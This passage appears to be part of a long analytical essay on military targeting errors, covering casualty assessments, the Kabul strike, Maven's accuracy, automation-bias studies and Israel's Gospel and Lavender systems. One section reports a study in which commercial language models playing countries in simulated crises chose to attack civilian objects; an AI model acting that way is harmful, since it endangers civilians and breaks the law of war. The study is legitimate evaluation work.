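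The Razzo file was fairly typical. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, analysed 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018, which the New York Times had obtained through information requests and lawsuits. The military had made at least 2,866 assessments, so more than half remained unreleased, and nobody outside the military knows whether they resemble the released ones.

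Assessors accepted 216 of the 1,311 reports as credible, about one in six. They visited the site of a strike once and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. None of the files contains a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action, though one mentions a "possible violation" of the rules of engagement. Assessors recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 percent of the credible cases. An absence of wrongdoing is weak evidence of accuracy because the law allows for honest mistakes.

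More than half of the rejected reports failed because staff found no strike in the log for that place and time, or too many to choose between. Some searches went wrong for simple reasons. After a strike on a funeral in western Mosul in January 2017, an officer looked for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case. The mourners had gathered at the dead man's home, as is usual in Iraq, and the Times found that 11 of them had died there.

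Khan and colleagues also visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted, and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the accepted cases they found both the exact spot and people who had been there. The official toll was about right where an outside group or journalist had already investigated on the ground, but the true toll was nearly double the official one where nobody had. The military's records mention dead or injured children in 27 percent of credible cases, compared with 62 percent in the Times' reporting.

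The worst discrepancy was at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. In July 2016, special operations forces bombed three "staging areas" there and reported killing 85 Islamic State fighters. A military investigation later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. Villagers told the Times that about 200 people had been sleeping in four houses on the edge of the hamlet every night for a month, because that edge was farthest from the fighting. The Times compiled the names of the dead house by house and counted more than 120. The villagers said no Islamic State fighters had been near the houses.

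### How often misidentification was the cause

The files and the site visits give quite different pictures of why civilians died.

| Cause | Credible cases in the files | Sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
| Failure to detect civilians | about 20% of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three quarters of casualties |
| Somebody entered the target area after launch | more than half of cases, 10% of casualties | no figure |
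| Secondary explosions | nearly a third of casualties | half of casualties |

One strike can go wrong in several ways, so the rows overlap. One of the deadliest examples of the last row is a 2015 Coalition strike on a car-bomb factory at Hawija, Iraq, which set off the explosives stored inside and killed as many as 70 people. Planners had correctly identified the factory but calculated that no civilians would be killed.

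Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, had expected the low figure for misidentification. He worked on a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2018 and told the Times that the study's final version omitted nearly all of his findings from the assessments. In a dissenting footnote that Khan quotes, he and a colleague cited research that ranked misidentification among the top two reasons American operations harm civilians. They wrote that military reports would probably undercount it systematically because there were few troops on the ground.

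This makes sense because assessors can see some kinds of mistake on video but not others. The video shows a cyclist who rides into the picture after the missile has left the aircraft. But if analysts take a farmer for a fighter, the video still appears to show a fighter dying, and only someone who knew the man can correct the record. The 4 percent therefore probably reflects what video can reveal about causes more than the causes themselves.

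The Times' 17 percent is better evidence but may also be low. Khan discusses Tokhar as a failure to detect civilians, but if the villagers are right, analysts also misidentified the target, mistaking four houses full of farmers for a military staging area. The 17 percent covers only strikes that hurt civilians, not all strikes, and reporters can most easily trace the ones that many people remember.

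### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The United States has released more about its drone strike in Kabul during the withdrawal from Afghanistan than about almost any other mistaken attack. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Commanders then received more than 60 pieces of intelligence in 36 hours about further attacks, and several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

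At 8:52 that morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that up to six drones were watching and that analysts associated with ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for an American aid organisation. Over the next eight hours, analysts followed the car as Ahmadi picked up a laptop, drove colleagues to and from work and loaded water containers to take home.

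*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) uses 66 pages of the first military investigation to describe how analysts interpreted what they saw. They took a package for explosives because of its "careful handling and size", and thought the car's "erratic route" matched ISIS-K instructions for avoiding cameras. When the car pulled into a courtyard near the airport, one official thought the courtyard was a likely staging point for the attack, largely because somebody shut the gate behind the car and somebody else was running. *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that the laptop bag also raised suspicion, because the airport bomber had used one.

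Long surveillance of this sort can make analysts more confident without making them more accurate. Suppose, hypothetically, that the car had a 1 in 100 chance of carrying a bomb, and that analysts then saw five suspicious things, each only 1.2 times as likely from a bomber as from an aid worker:

odds = 1/99 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 1/40, or a probability of about 2.5%

If the analysts wrongly believe that each is three times as likely from a bomber:

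odds = 1/99 × 3⁵ ≈ 2.5, or a probability of about 71%

With five more such observations they would be nearly certain.

The missile hit at 4:53 p.m. and killed ten people, seven of them children. U.S. Central Command (2021) announced that it was "confident we successfully hit the target", that secondary explosions indicated a large quantity of explosives in the car, and that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. Yet members of the strike team had learned within 20 minutes that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties on the video. Within three hours, analysts reviewing the footage frame by frame had concluded that three children were dead, and an officer had told two senior commanders. A later statement that day didn't mention these findings. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous".

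Investigations by the New York Times and the Washington Post overturned the official account (summarised in Michigan Public's *Reports*, 2021). The Times interviewed more than a dozen of Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and used video to retrace his day. It found no evidence of explosives and identified the "safe house" where he had stopped as his boss's home. A week later, on 17 September, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted the mistake. He said the fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car.

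The profile may have correctly described someone else. The next day, militants fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 metres from the compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. But the Corolla is one of the most common cars in Kabul, so the description fitted many innocent drivers.

### Confirmation bias

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then reinvestigated the strike from scratch and interviewed 29 people under oath. His report is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a fact sheet, gives his conclusions. He found no violation of law and blamed execution errors together with "confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Said told reporters that the main failure was inferring that the intelligence referred to that house and that car, rather than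 the intelligence itself.

Said also found that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, though this was apparent only on careful review without time pressure. A CIA drone had also detected children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. This doesn't appear in the pages of the first investigation that the Times obtained.

He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing, and a review of how strike teams check for civilians. But he limited these to urgent, defensive strikes in cities, reasoning that other strikes allow days of surveillance. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the problem isn't limited to such strikes, and I think the released files support this. In the Times' ground sample, misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far in advance.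 In his briefing, transcribed by U.S. Central Command, McKenzie said the Kabul strike was "not a rushed strike", although he also said there had been no time to study the pattern of life.

Similar reasoning appears in the files on Iraq and Syria. In November 2016 a special operations task force bombed what it believed was an explosives factory north of Raqqa. Its evidence was white bags at the site, trucks coming and going, and secondary explosions after the first missile. A military review found that the apparent explosions were reflections from a nearby building, and that the factory was more likely a cotton gin. The task force still called it a legitimate target, now because Islamic State controlled most of Syria's cotton. According to Airwars, a strike in Raqqa that December killed at least seven civilians after the Coalition watched the building for six hours and wrongly judged that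 the victims were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests.

### Somalia without site visits

Researchers can't visit strike sites, as Khan and Gopal did, in territory held by al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group that controls much of southern Somalia. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) examines five incidents in the Lower Shabelle region between October 2017 and December 2018, in which 14 civilians died and eight were injured. Amnesty's researchers interviewed 65 witnesses and survivors, either in government-held areas or over encrypted calls, and compared their accounts with satellite images, photographs and interviews with medical staff.

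In two incidents, the target was apparently a vehicle carrying suspected fighters, and the strike killed people nearby. The other three look more like misidentification. Near the village of Darusalaam, a strike killed three farmers who were camping by the road after irrigating their fields late at night, which is normal practice there. Near Gobanle, a strike on a vehicle killed two well-diggers and a telephone company employee, along with a suspected al-Shabaab member whose presence may have led analysts to count all four as fighters.

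Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who had commanded American special operations forces in Africa, told Amnesty that since 2017 the military had treated any man of military age seen with known al-Shabaab members in certain areas as a legitimate target. Africa Command denied this. If Bolduc was right, an official checking the Gobanle strike against the military's rules would have found no error.

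Africa Command confirmed strikes matching the dates and places of four of the five incidents, so most of the dispute was about who had died. It said civilian casualties did not appear likely, citing contradictory intelligence that it couldn't disclose. It found no record of a strike matching the fifth, an explosion in the hamlet of Illimey.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had counted at least 25 American strikes in the region over the period, so Amnesty's five incidents would be about a fifth of them. The similarity to Khan and Gopal's rate is probably a coincidence, because Amnesty chose incidents where people had alleged civilian deaths and didn't establish that the other strikes had killed no civilians.

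### El Burr

When Amnesty published its findings in March 2019, officials replied that they had investigated 18 reports of civilian casualties since 2017 and found none credible, according to Daily Sabah (2019). But the military had already established that one strike had killed civilians. On 1 April 2018 a drone attacked a vehicle near El Burr in central Somalia. Its crew saw a "survivor" after the first explosion and fired again. The crew had seen two people, a woman named Luul and her small daughter Mariam, according to the Mail & Guardian. An investigating officer from the responsible task force, appointed within weeks, quickly concluded that his unit had killed a woman and a child, but doubted that anyone would ever identify them.

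Africa Command later blamed a reporting error for taking a year to admit the two deaths. Airwars notes that Congress had been misled in the meantime, and estimates that up to four civilians were killed. Although the military had investigated the strike internally, it took seven years and information from outside groups to reach the current official count of three, which may still be too low.

### What witnesses, ruins and video can settle

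Survivors have reasons to mislead investigators. In Iraq, a family might well hide a fighter among its dead, because being taken for Islamic State sympathisers could be dangerous. Khan and Gopal's door-to-door maps and lists of suspected Islamic State sites provided a check, since neighbours had no obvious reason to protect one another's fighters. Researchers working by phone have fewer such checks. Al-Shabaab bans phones with cameras and may punish people for speaking to outsiders, so photographs are scarce and the witnesses who come forward may not be typical.

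Small errors in testimony are a poor reason to reject it. The military dismissed reports that a strike on an electrical substation in Mosul in April 2015 had killed dozens of people, citing "discrepancies in eyewitness accounts". One witness had correctly described three bombs but got the timing of the third wrong. The military reversed its decision after the Times visited and told it that at least 18 civilians had died.

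Bodies and documents are often missing. Survivors at Tokhar spent nearly two weeks digging and never found some of the dead. In rural southern Afghanistan, villagers asked reporters where they could get a death certificate, so the Times checked names against tombstones. A tombstone shows that a man died, but not whether he was a fighter. Evidence of fighters can also disappear, because they take their weapons and their dead with them when they can. A finding of "no discernible target" a year after a strike is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, though Khan and Gopal went to their sites fairly soon after Islamic State had left.

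Strike video is most reliable for physical facts, such as when a missile hit, where a car had been and whether a child walked across a courtyard, though analysts can get even these wrong at first. In Ramadi in 2015, operators saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building, and a later review on a 62-inch screen found that the object was a child. Video shows much less about people under a roof or an awning. A strike on a motorcyclist near Mosul University in 2016 killed five bystanders, including one under a fruit seller's tarpaulin and another under the awning of an ice-cream shop. The military recorded two injuries, both to people who had been visible before the strike.

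Footage from after a strike is often too short to show the dead, because rescuers tend to wait for fear of being mistaken for fighters and hit by a second missile. In January 2017 the Coalition bombed a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul, and assessors rejected a report of civilian deaths based on 82 seconds of video. Sixteen civilians had died in three homes, while the fighters' actual house down the street was untouched. The Pentagon accepted this in 2020, after years of questions from the Times. An analyst who recorded strike imagery told the Times that superiors would have the cameras pointed elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target. If that happened often, the strikes with the worst errors would have the least footage.

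Video also cannot reliably confirm that a strike killed its intended target. In 2016 the military announced that it had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for Islamic State, in a house in Mosul. Four civilians died there, and months later Turkish authorities arrested Prakash as he crossed the border from Syria.

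## Tests of targeting models and of the people who review them

After a strike, investigators have to reconstruct who was there, whereas testers run a model on images that are already labelled. Testers can therefore see which launchers the model missed and which water tankers it correctly did not flag. From these results they can calculate recall and the false positive rate, which strike records almost never provide.

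A model's test results hold only for images like those in the test. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) defines accuracy as the probability of an acceptable response to an input "sampled from a given distribution", and recommends comparing the test data with what the system will meet in use. The share of a model's flags that are correct also depends on how many of the images show a target. If half the images in a test show a rocket launcher, and a model finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other images, about 95 percent of its flags will be correct.

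Targets are much rarer in a search of satellite imagery. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced Maven's vision models, compared such searches with automated passport gates in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. A traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the picture at a gate, but a target fills about 0.02 percent of a picture taken from space. If we divide such a picture into 5,000 target-sized squares, the same model would raise about 250 false alarms while looking for one launcher.

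Exercises mainly test whether the parts of a system work together. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise in late 2020, according to C4ISRNET, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images of an army base in North Carolina and found an inflatable tank, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile system. This showed that the connection worked, but finding one tank that the organisers had placed in the open is an easy test of recognition. After later exercises, *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. This comparison doesn't show how many of the targets were correct.

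A model that scores well can also fail after a small change in conditions. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force model that had learned to find a missile using data from one sensor. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the model was right about 25 percent of the time when the sensor's angle changed, but it still reported 90 percent confidence. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) treats warning the user about low-confidence results as part of what makes a system reliable. That safeguard would have failed here, because a reviewer who saw 100 detections marked "90 percent" would have expected ten mistakes when there were about 75.

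### Maven's published scores

Maven's first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017. A week into combat trials, it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

The most commonly quoted figures are lower and come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. According to York's (2024) summary in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article about Maven in Ukraine, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was closer to 60 percent and fell to 30 percent in snow. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) instead reports that accuracy can drop below 30 percent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can abruptly change the landscape.

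Snow seems more likely, because *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the Bloomberg report, explains that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped elsewhere. Katrina Manson, who covers Maven for Bloomberg, said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the early models weren't adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". Engineers sometimes retrained them overnight. The two versions may not conflict, since a model trained on deserts could also fail in a desert if a sandstorm had changed how it looked.

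The 60 and 84 percent figures appear to be recall, the share of real tanks that the model or the soldier recognised. Neither summary gives the false positive rate, so we can't tell how often Maven called a tractor a tank. That rate matters more to an auditor of strikes, because mistaking a tractor for a tank could get a civilian killed, while missing a tank would not do so directly.

The scores also date from early 2024 at the latest, which is old for this field. NGA's undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's achievements improving its models "to meet or exceed human" performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. This is plausible, since computer vision has improved a lot and the agency planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling images. But the agency doesn't publish the scores, the test images or the number of analysts it compared with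 the models. When The Cipher Brief asked Whitworth how the work was progressing, the figure he gave was for speed, an 80 percent improvement in latency in a year. NGA has launched a pilot scheme to accredit vision models, which could eventually produce comparable scores.

Measured human performance can also vary, even on a simple task. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes three experiments in which people misread 2.5, 1.51 and 2.37 percent of handwritten digits. The highest error rate is about two thirds above the lowest, so a claim that a model beats human analysts means little without details of who the analysts were, how long they had and how tired they were.

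### From a tank to a combatant

A vision model labels what is visible in a picture. If it correctly identifies an enemy tank, the tank is almost certainly a lawful target. But a model can correctly label a man and his rifle without showing whether he belongs to an armed group or is taking part in the fighting.

Suppose a district has 1,000 men, of whom 100 are fighters. All the fighters carry rifles, and so do a third of the other 900. A model that detects rifles without a single mistake would flag 400 men, and only 100 of them would be fighters:

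object accuracy = 100%, but precision for fighters = 100 ÷ 400 = 25%

To measure the second number, testers would need data on people whose status had been independently established. The SKYNET analysts had data on seven known couriers. Images of tanks are far easier to label, which is probably one reason the published scores are for objects.

How well a model that recognises objects can identify enemies depends on where a force uses it. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that officials expect to accept more risk from algorithms in a war at sea than in a city, because a miss at sea hits water rather than civilians. They argue that once commercial ships have had time to leave an area, almost anything still there is an enemy vessel. A model that can only detect "a ship" might have high precision there, because most of the ships it could detect would be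 enemy ships. The same model would be dangerous in an ordinary fishing ground, although its score on a standard set of ship images would be identical.

### Errors in a chain of models

A nomination usually depends on several judgements. A vision model might identify a truck as a rocket launcher, fusion software might link it to an intercepted call, a translation model might translate the call into English, and a language model might summarise the reports for a commander. If four independent steps are each right 95 percent of the time, all four will be right only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). Of 1,000 nominations, about 185 would contain at least one mistake, even though every component could pass a test that requires 95 percent accuracy. Not all of those mistakes would change the decision, since a mistranslated greeting may not matter. Still, an evaluator who reports only four separate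 scores of 95 percent gives a misleading impression of the whole system.

Assuming that the four steps err independently gives a share of error-free nominations close to the lowest possible. That share would be 80 percent if no two errors fell on the same nomination, and 95 percent if all four steps failed on exactly the same cases.

Shared errors do much more harm when the steps are meant to check one another. Suppose four sources each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly confirming a target that isn't military. If they are independent, all four will wrongly confirm the same target about once in 160,000 cases (0.05⁴). But if all four rely on the same outdated record for 2 percent of such targets, and that record lists them as military, at least one in 50 will get four wrong confirmations, which is at least 3,200 times as many. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he wanted "multiple sources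 overlapping" before calling an identification confident, but overlap helps only if the sources don't share their data.

The strike on the school in Minab appears to have involved this kind of error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a database note identifying a site as a school, and that some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps. A public map would be a useful check because someone outside the military compiled it.

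Errors can also pass between the model and the analyst. NGA plans to convert analysts' recorded observations into training labels and to increase their feedback to the models. That should help when analysts correct the software. But if they mostly accept its labels, its errors will enter the next model's training data, and the analyst and the model will agree more often without either becoming more accurate. Manson told Hendrix that when she observed the people building Maven's platform in 2023 and 2024, humans took part at six points in their decision cycle, and computers were replacing them at three. Each person removed had been a possible check on the others.

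### Language models in simulated crises

Tests of vision models measure recognition, but language models that suggest courses of action also need testing for which actions they recommend. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which models played countries and chose their actions over several turns. The models were the ordinary commercial or public versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

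Drinkall's "civilian target rate" measures how readily a model attacks civilian objects, which the law forbids. A second rate covers dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military. Drinkall also assigns strikes a simulated civilian toll, modelled on military planners' casualty estimates, and records the average and maximum toll that each model accepted.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, with average simulated tolls of 28.4 and 17.6. The toll rose from 16.5 in the early turns of the crises to 27.7 in the late turns. A tester who asked each model one question about one target would have missed this increase.

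If Drinkall divided the 90 simulations equally, each model had 30, and the highest and lowest breach rates would mean breaches in 20 and 5 simulations. With so few simulations, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the lowest rate runs from about 7 to 34 percent. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the rates, at least for the models with the highest and lowest rates.

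These rates can't be added to Maven's scores, because they count deliberate choices of civilian targets, not misidentifications. In most of the mistaken strikes that investigators have examined, the attackers thought the target was military. Drinkall compares the models only with one another, not with officers playing the same crises, so the results don't show whether a human staff would have done better. A model playing a country also has much more freedom than one that summarises reports for a targeting officer.

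Drinkall presents the work as a demonstration of a method, not a prediction of how specially adapted military systems behave. The models tested are also old now. Scale AI had already fine-tuned Llama 3 into a military planning tool, Defense Llama, by November 2024, and that training could have made its choices better or worse than those of the public version. Still, the choice of model can change the number of civilian strikes almost fourfold in the same scenarios. Since Maven has replaced its language models within the past year and lets some users choose among them, a test of one model is weak evidence about another.

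### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The usual safeguard against these errors is to have a person review the machine's output. Reviewers can rely on the machine more than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject its advice even when it would probably improve the decision, which they call algorithm aversion.

In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults for automation bias and algorithm aversion. The participants came from the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, and those from China and Russia all lived in cities. Horowitz and Kahn reported in 2024 that people who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than people who knew more. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the sample included few experts.

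Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the image obscured. They gave an answer, then usually received advice from what the survey described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing.

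| | Public, 25 or younger | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's right answer, share of all easier AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

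Kahn and colleagues emphasise the 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures. These understate the problem, because in about half of the rounds the advice was right and couldn't mislead anyone. The adjusted figures in the third row come from a regression that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. A cadet's estimated odds of giving way to wrong advice were about 39 percent of a civilian's. The statistical uncertainty is wide, from roughly 19 to 81 percent, because cadets gave way to wrong advice only 20 times.

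The 45 percent figure for algorithm aversion is probably an artefact of how the researchers counted rejections. Cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, so the advice was correct in about 258. The researchers counted 229 rejections of correct advice, or nearly nine in ten. But cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so in most of those 258 rounds the advice must have matched the answer they had already given. The researchers defined following the advice as switching to it, so they seem to have counted cadets who were right from the start, and stayed right, as rejecting it. The study therefore doesn't show that aversion is more common than automation bias, though Kahn and colleagues conclude that it is.

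The cadets' lower rate of automation bias looks real, but the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may help, but knowledge of AI made no detectable difference in the regression. The cadets also all attended one American academy and answered three years after the civilians, who came from several countries.

Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1 percent of the time) as after advice from an AI (6.5 percent). The adviser's track record mattered more to them. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it described the adviser as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians. The cadets' response to it is reassuring only if the description is accurate, since an officer who trusts a system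 described as well tested would also have trusted the Air Force model whose confidence score was 90 percent.

### A reviewer with seconds per target

We can use the experiment to make a rough estimate of what a quick review is worth. Suppose a reviewer's first look is as accurate as the practice rounds. A wrong label then gets through if the reviewer makes the same mistake unaided, or sees the right answer and gives way:

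wrong labels approved by cadets = 23% + 8% = 31%

wrong labels approved by civilians = 48% + 18% = 66%

The cadets would catch about two thirds of the wrong labels, a good result for a few seconds' work. They would miss most of the others because they misread the picture, not because they deferred to the machine.

The cadets could check the advice only because the answer was in the picture. In the harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could have verified the advice, and Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their analysis of automation bias. A reviewer deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group usually cannot verify the advice either. Early press accounts described 20-second reviews in Israel, though Kahn and colleagues think those accounts were probably wrong. Reviews of that length would have been longer than the cadets' time limit, but a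 photograph cannot show whether a man belongs to an armed group.

Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general, thinks operators can second-guess AI in narrow uses, where they have a good intuition of what the result should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). This applies well to aircraft recognition, but not to a score that software has calculated from thousands of phone records.

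The experiment probably makes people look more independent than they would be in an operations centre. Participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the machine's yellow box first. The AI was also right only about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Maven's remaining mistakes may therefore become harder for reviewers to catch as it improves. Participants also judged only ten aircraft in about 12 minutes, while an analyst might review hundreds of targets over a night shift. According to GZERO Media, Manson thinks the pace of the real process is quietly eroding the ability to cross-check.

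Other differences could make real reviewers better than the cadets. Real reviewers have more training, more sources and colleagues to ask, and their mistakes have more serious consequences (the cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course marks for taking part). But stress can push people towards the wrong answer when the machine is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of a civilian aircraft. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a pilot in an earlier test who turned off the AI assistant before it could help.

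The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't point it out. These may be the worst errors in targeting. If software marks a truck but not the family behind it, the reviewer has no advice to accept or reject. At the sites Khan and colleagues visited, failure to detect civilians was more than twice as common as misidentification.

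A more realistic test would include a machine that fails under particular conditions, as Maven did in snow, and check whether reviewers learn when to distrust it. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) uses this design in a task unrelated to targeting. Its simulated AI advises people whether to carry out or abort a planned trajectory. In the second experiment, the AI is right 60 percent of the time and fails in specific weather, so the researchers can test both whether people notice that it is unreliable and whether they work out when it fails.

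### What machines catch

People miss a great deal too, mainly because there is far more imagery than anyone can watch. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts for that company alone. A model that finds only 60 percent of the tanks but looks at every image will find far more of them than analysts who find 84 percent but have time for a tenth of the images:

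machine = 60% × 100% = 60% of all tanks

analysts = 84% × 10% = 8.4% of all tanks

A machine that is worse than a person can help even with images that the person examines. If Maven missed 40 percent of tanks and a soldier independently missed 16 percent, together they would miss 40% × 16% = 6.4 percent. The gain would be smaller if both struggled with the same camouflaged tanks, and combining their detections would also combine their false alarms. According to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*, analysts went through 40 percent more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision. That is evidence of wider coverage, but it doesn't show how many of the additional detections were right.

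Direct evidence that models catch what people overlook is mostly anecdotal. Manson told Bateman that before Maven, five people might watch one drone feed all day and still miss a lot. She told Hendrix that when the project first took its algorithms to an American base in Somalia, the boxes marking detections flickered because the software processed each frame of video separately. It also flagged everything, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Later, after a specialist had worked with the analysts to adjust the software, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen. Measuring how often it finds people whom analysts miss, and how often it mistakes bushes for people, would take a controlled test.

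Human fatigue is a more general argument for using models. Trajectory Magazine describes labelling imagery as tedious work that can lead to burnout and fatigue-driven errors, and software doesn't tire. A model may therefore be most useful when a human reviewer is least able to check it.

Models might also help protect civilians. In Kabul, analysts working under time pressure missed a child who was visible in the drone video before launch. A model that only detected children could have been checking the same video without having to classify what the car was carrying. Maven's published scores don't show how reliably it would have found the child.

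## Leaked evidence on Israel's use of AI in Gaza

The published scores for Maven cover objects such as tanks. The best-known accuracy figure for software that nominated people as targets during a war comes from Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian online outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Israel had begun bombing Gaza on 7 October 2023, the day Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. The officers described two systems, the Gospel, which nominated buildings, and Lavender, which nominated people.

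### The Gospel

*'A Mass Assassination Factory'* (Abraham, 2023) revealed the officers' account of the Gospel in November 2023. The system could generate targets "almost automatically", according to an extract in Longreads (2023). The army said on its website that it used the Gospel to "produce targets at a fast pace", according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The report described an increase "from 50 targets a year to 100 a day".

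In early November the army said its target division had identified more than 12,000 targets. At 100 a day, the Gospel would have supplied about 3,000 in the first month of the war. Either it ran much faster, or most of the 12,000 came from older lists and other sources. By mid-December Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, and the army claimed that the Gospel was helping it find the enemy quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Critics called the system unproven, and target counts don't help settle whether it works as the army claimed.

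According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel reportedly identified tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacked to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. The test of a correct nomination differs for each kind of target. A tunnel nomination is correct if the tunnel exists, while the nomination of a house depends on the judgement that a militant lives there. With a power target, the software could identify the building correctly and the strike could still hit a civilian object.

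### How Lavender scored people

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports the accounts of six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. They described Lavender as software that analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its developers fed it data on known members, and it looked for people who resembled them.

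The officers didn't list the features the system used. But a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine". His examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. In a war that drives most people from their homes, the last two are weak evidence that someone is a militant.

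In February 2023, Unit 8200's head of data science gave a presentation on a tool that Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used "positive unlabeled learning", in which the training data consist of some known militants and a much larger group whom nobody has classified. Because such data include no confirmed civilians, when the software flags someone from the unclassified group, its developers need some other check to tell whether they have found a hidden militant or made a mistake.

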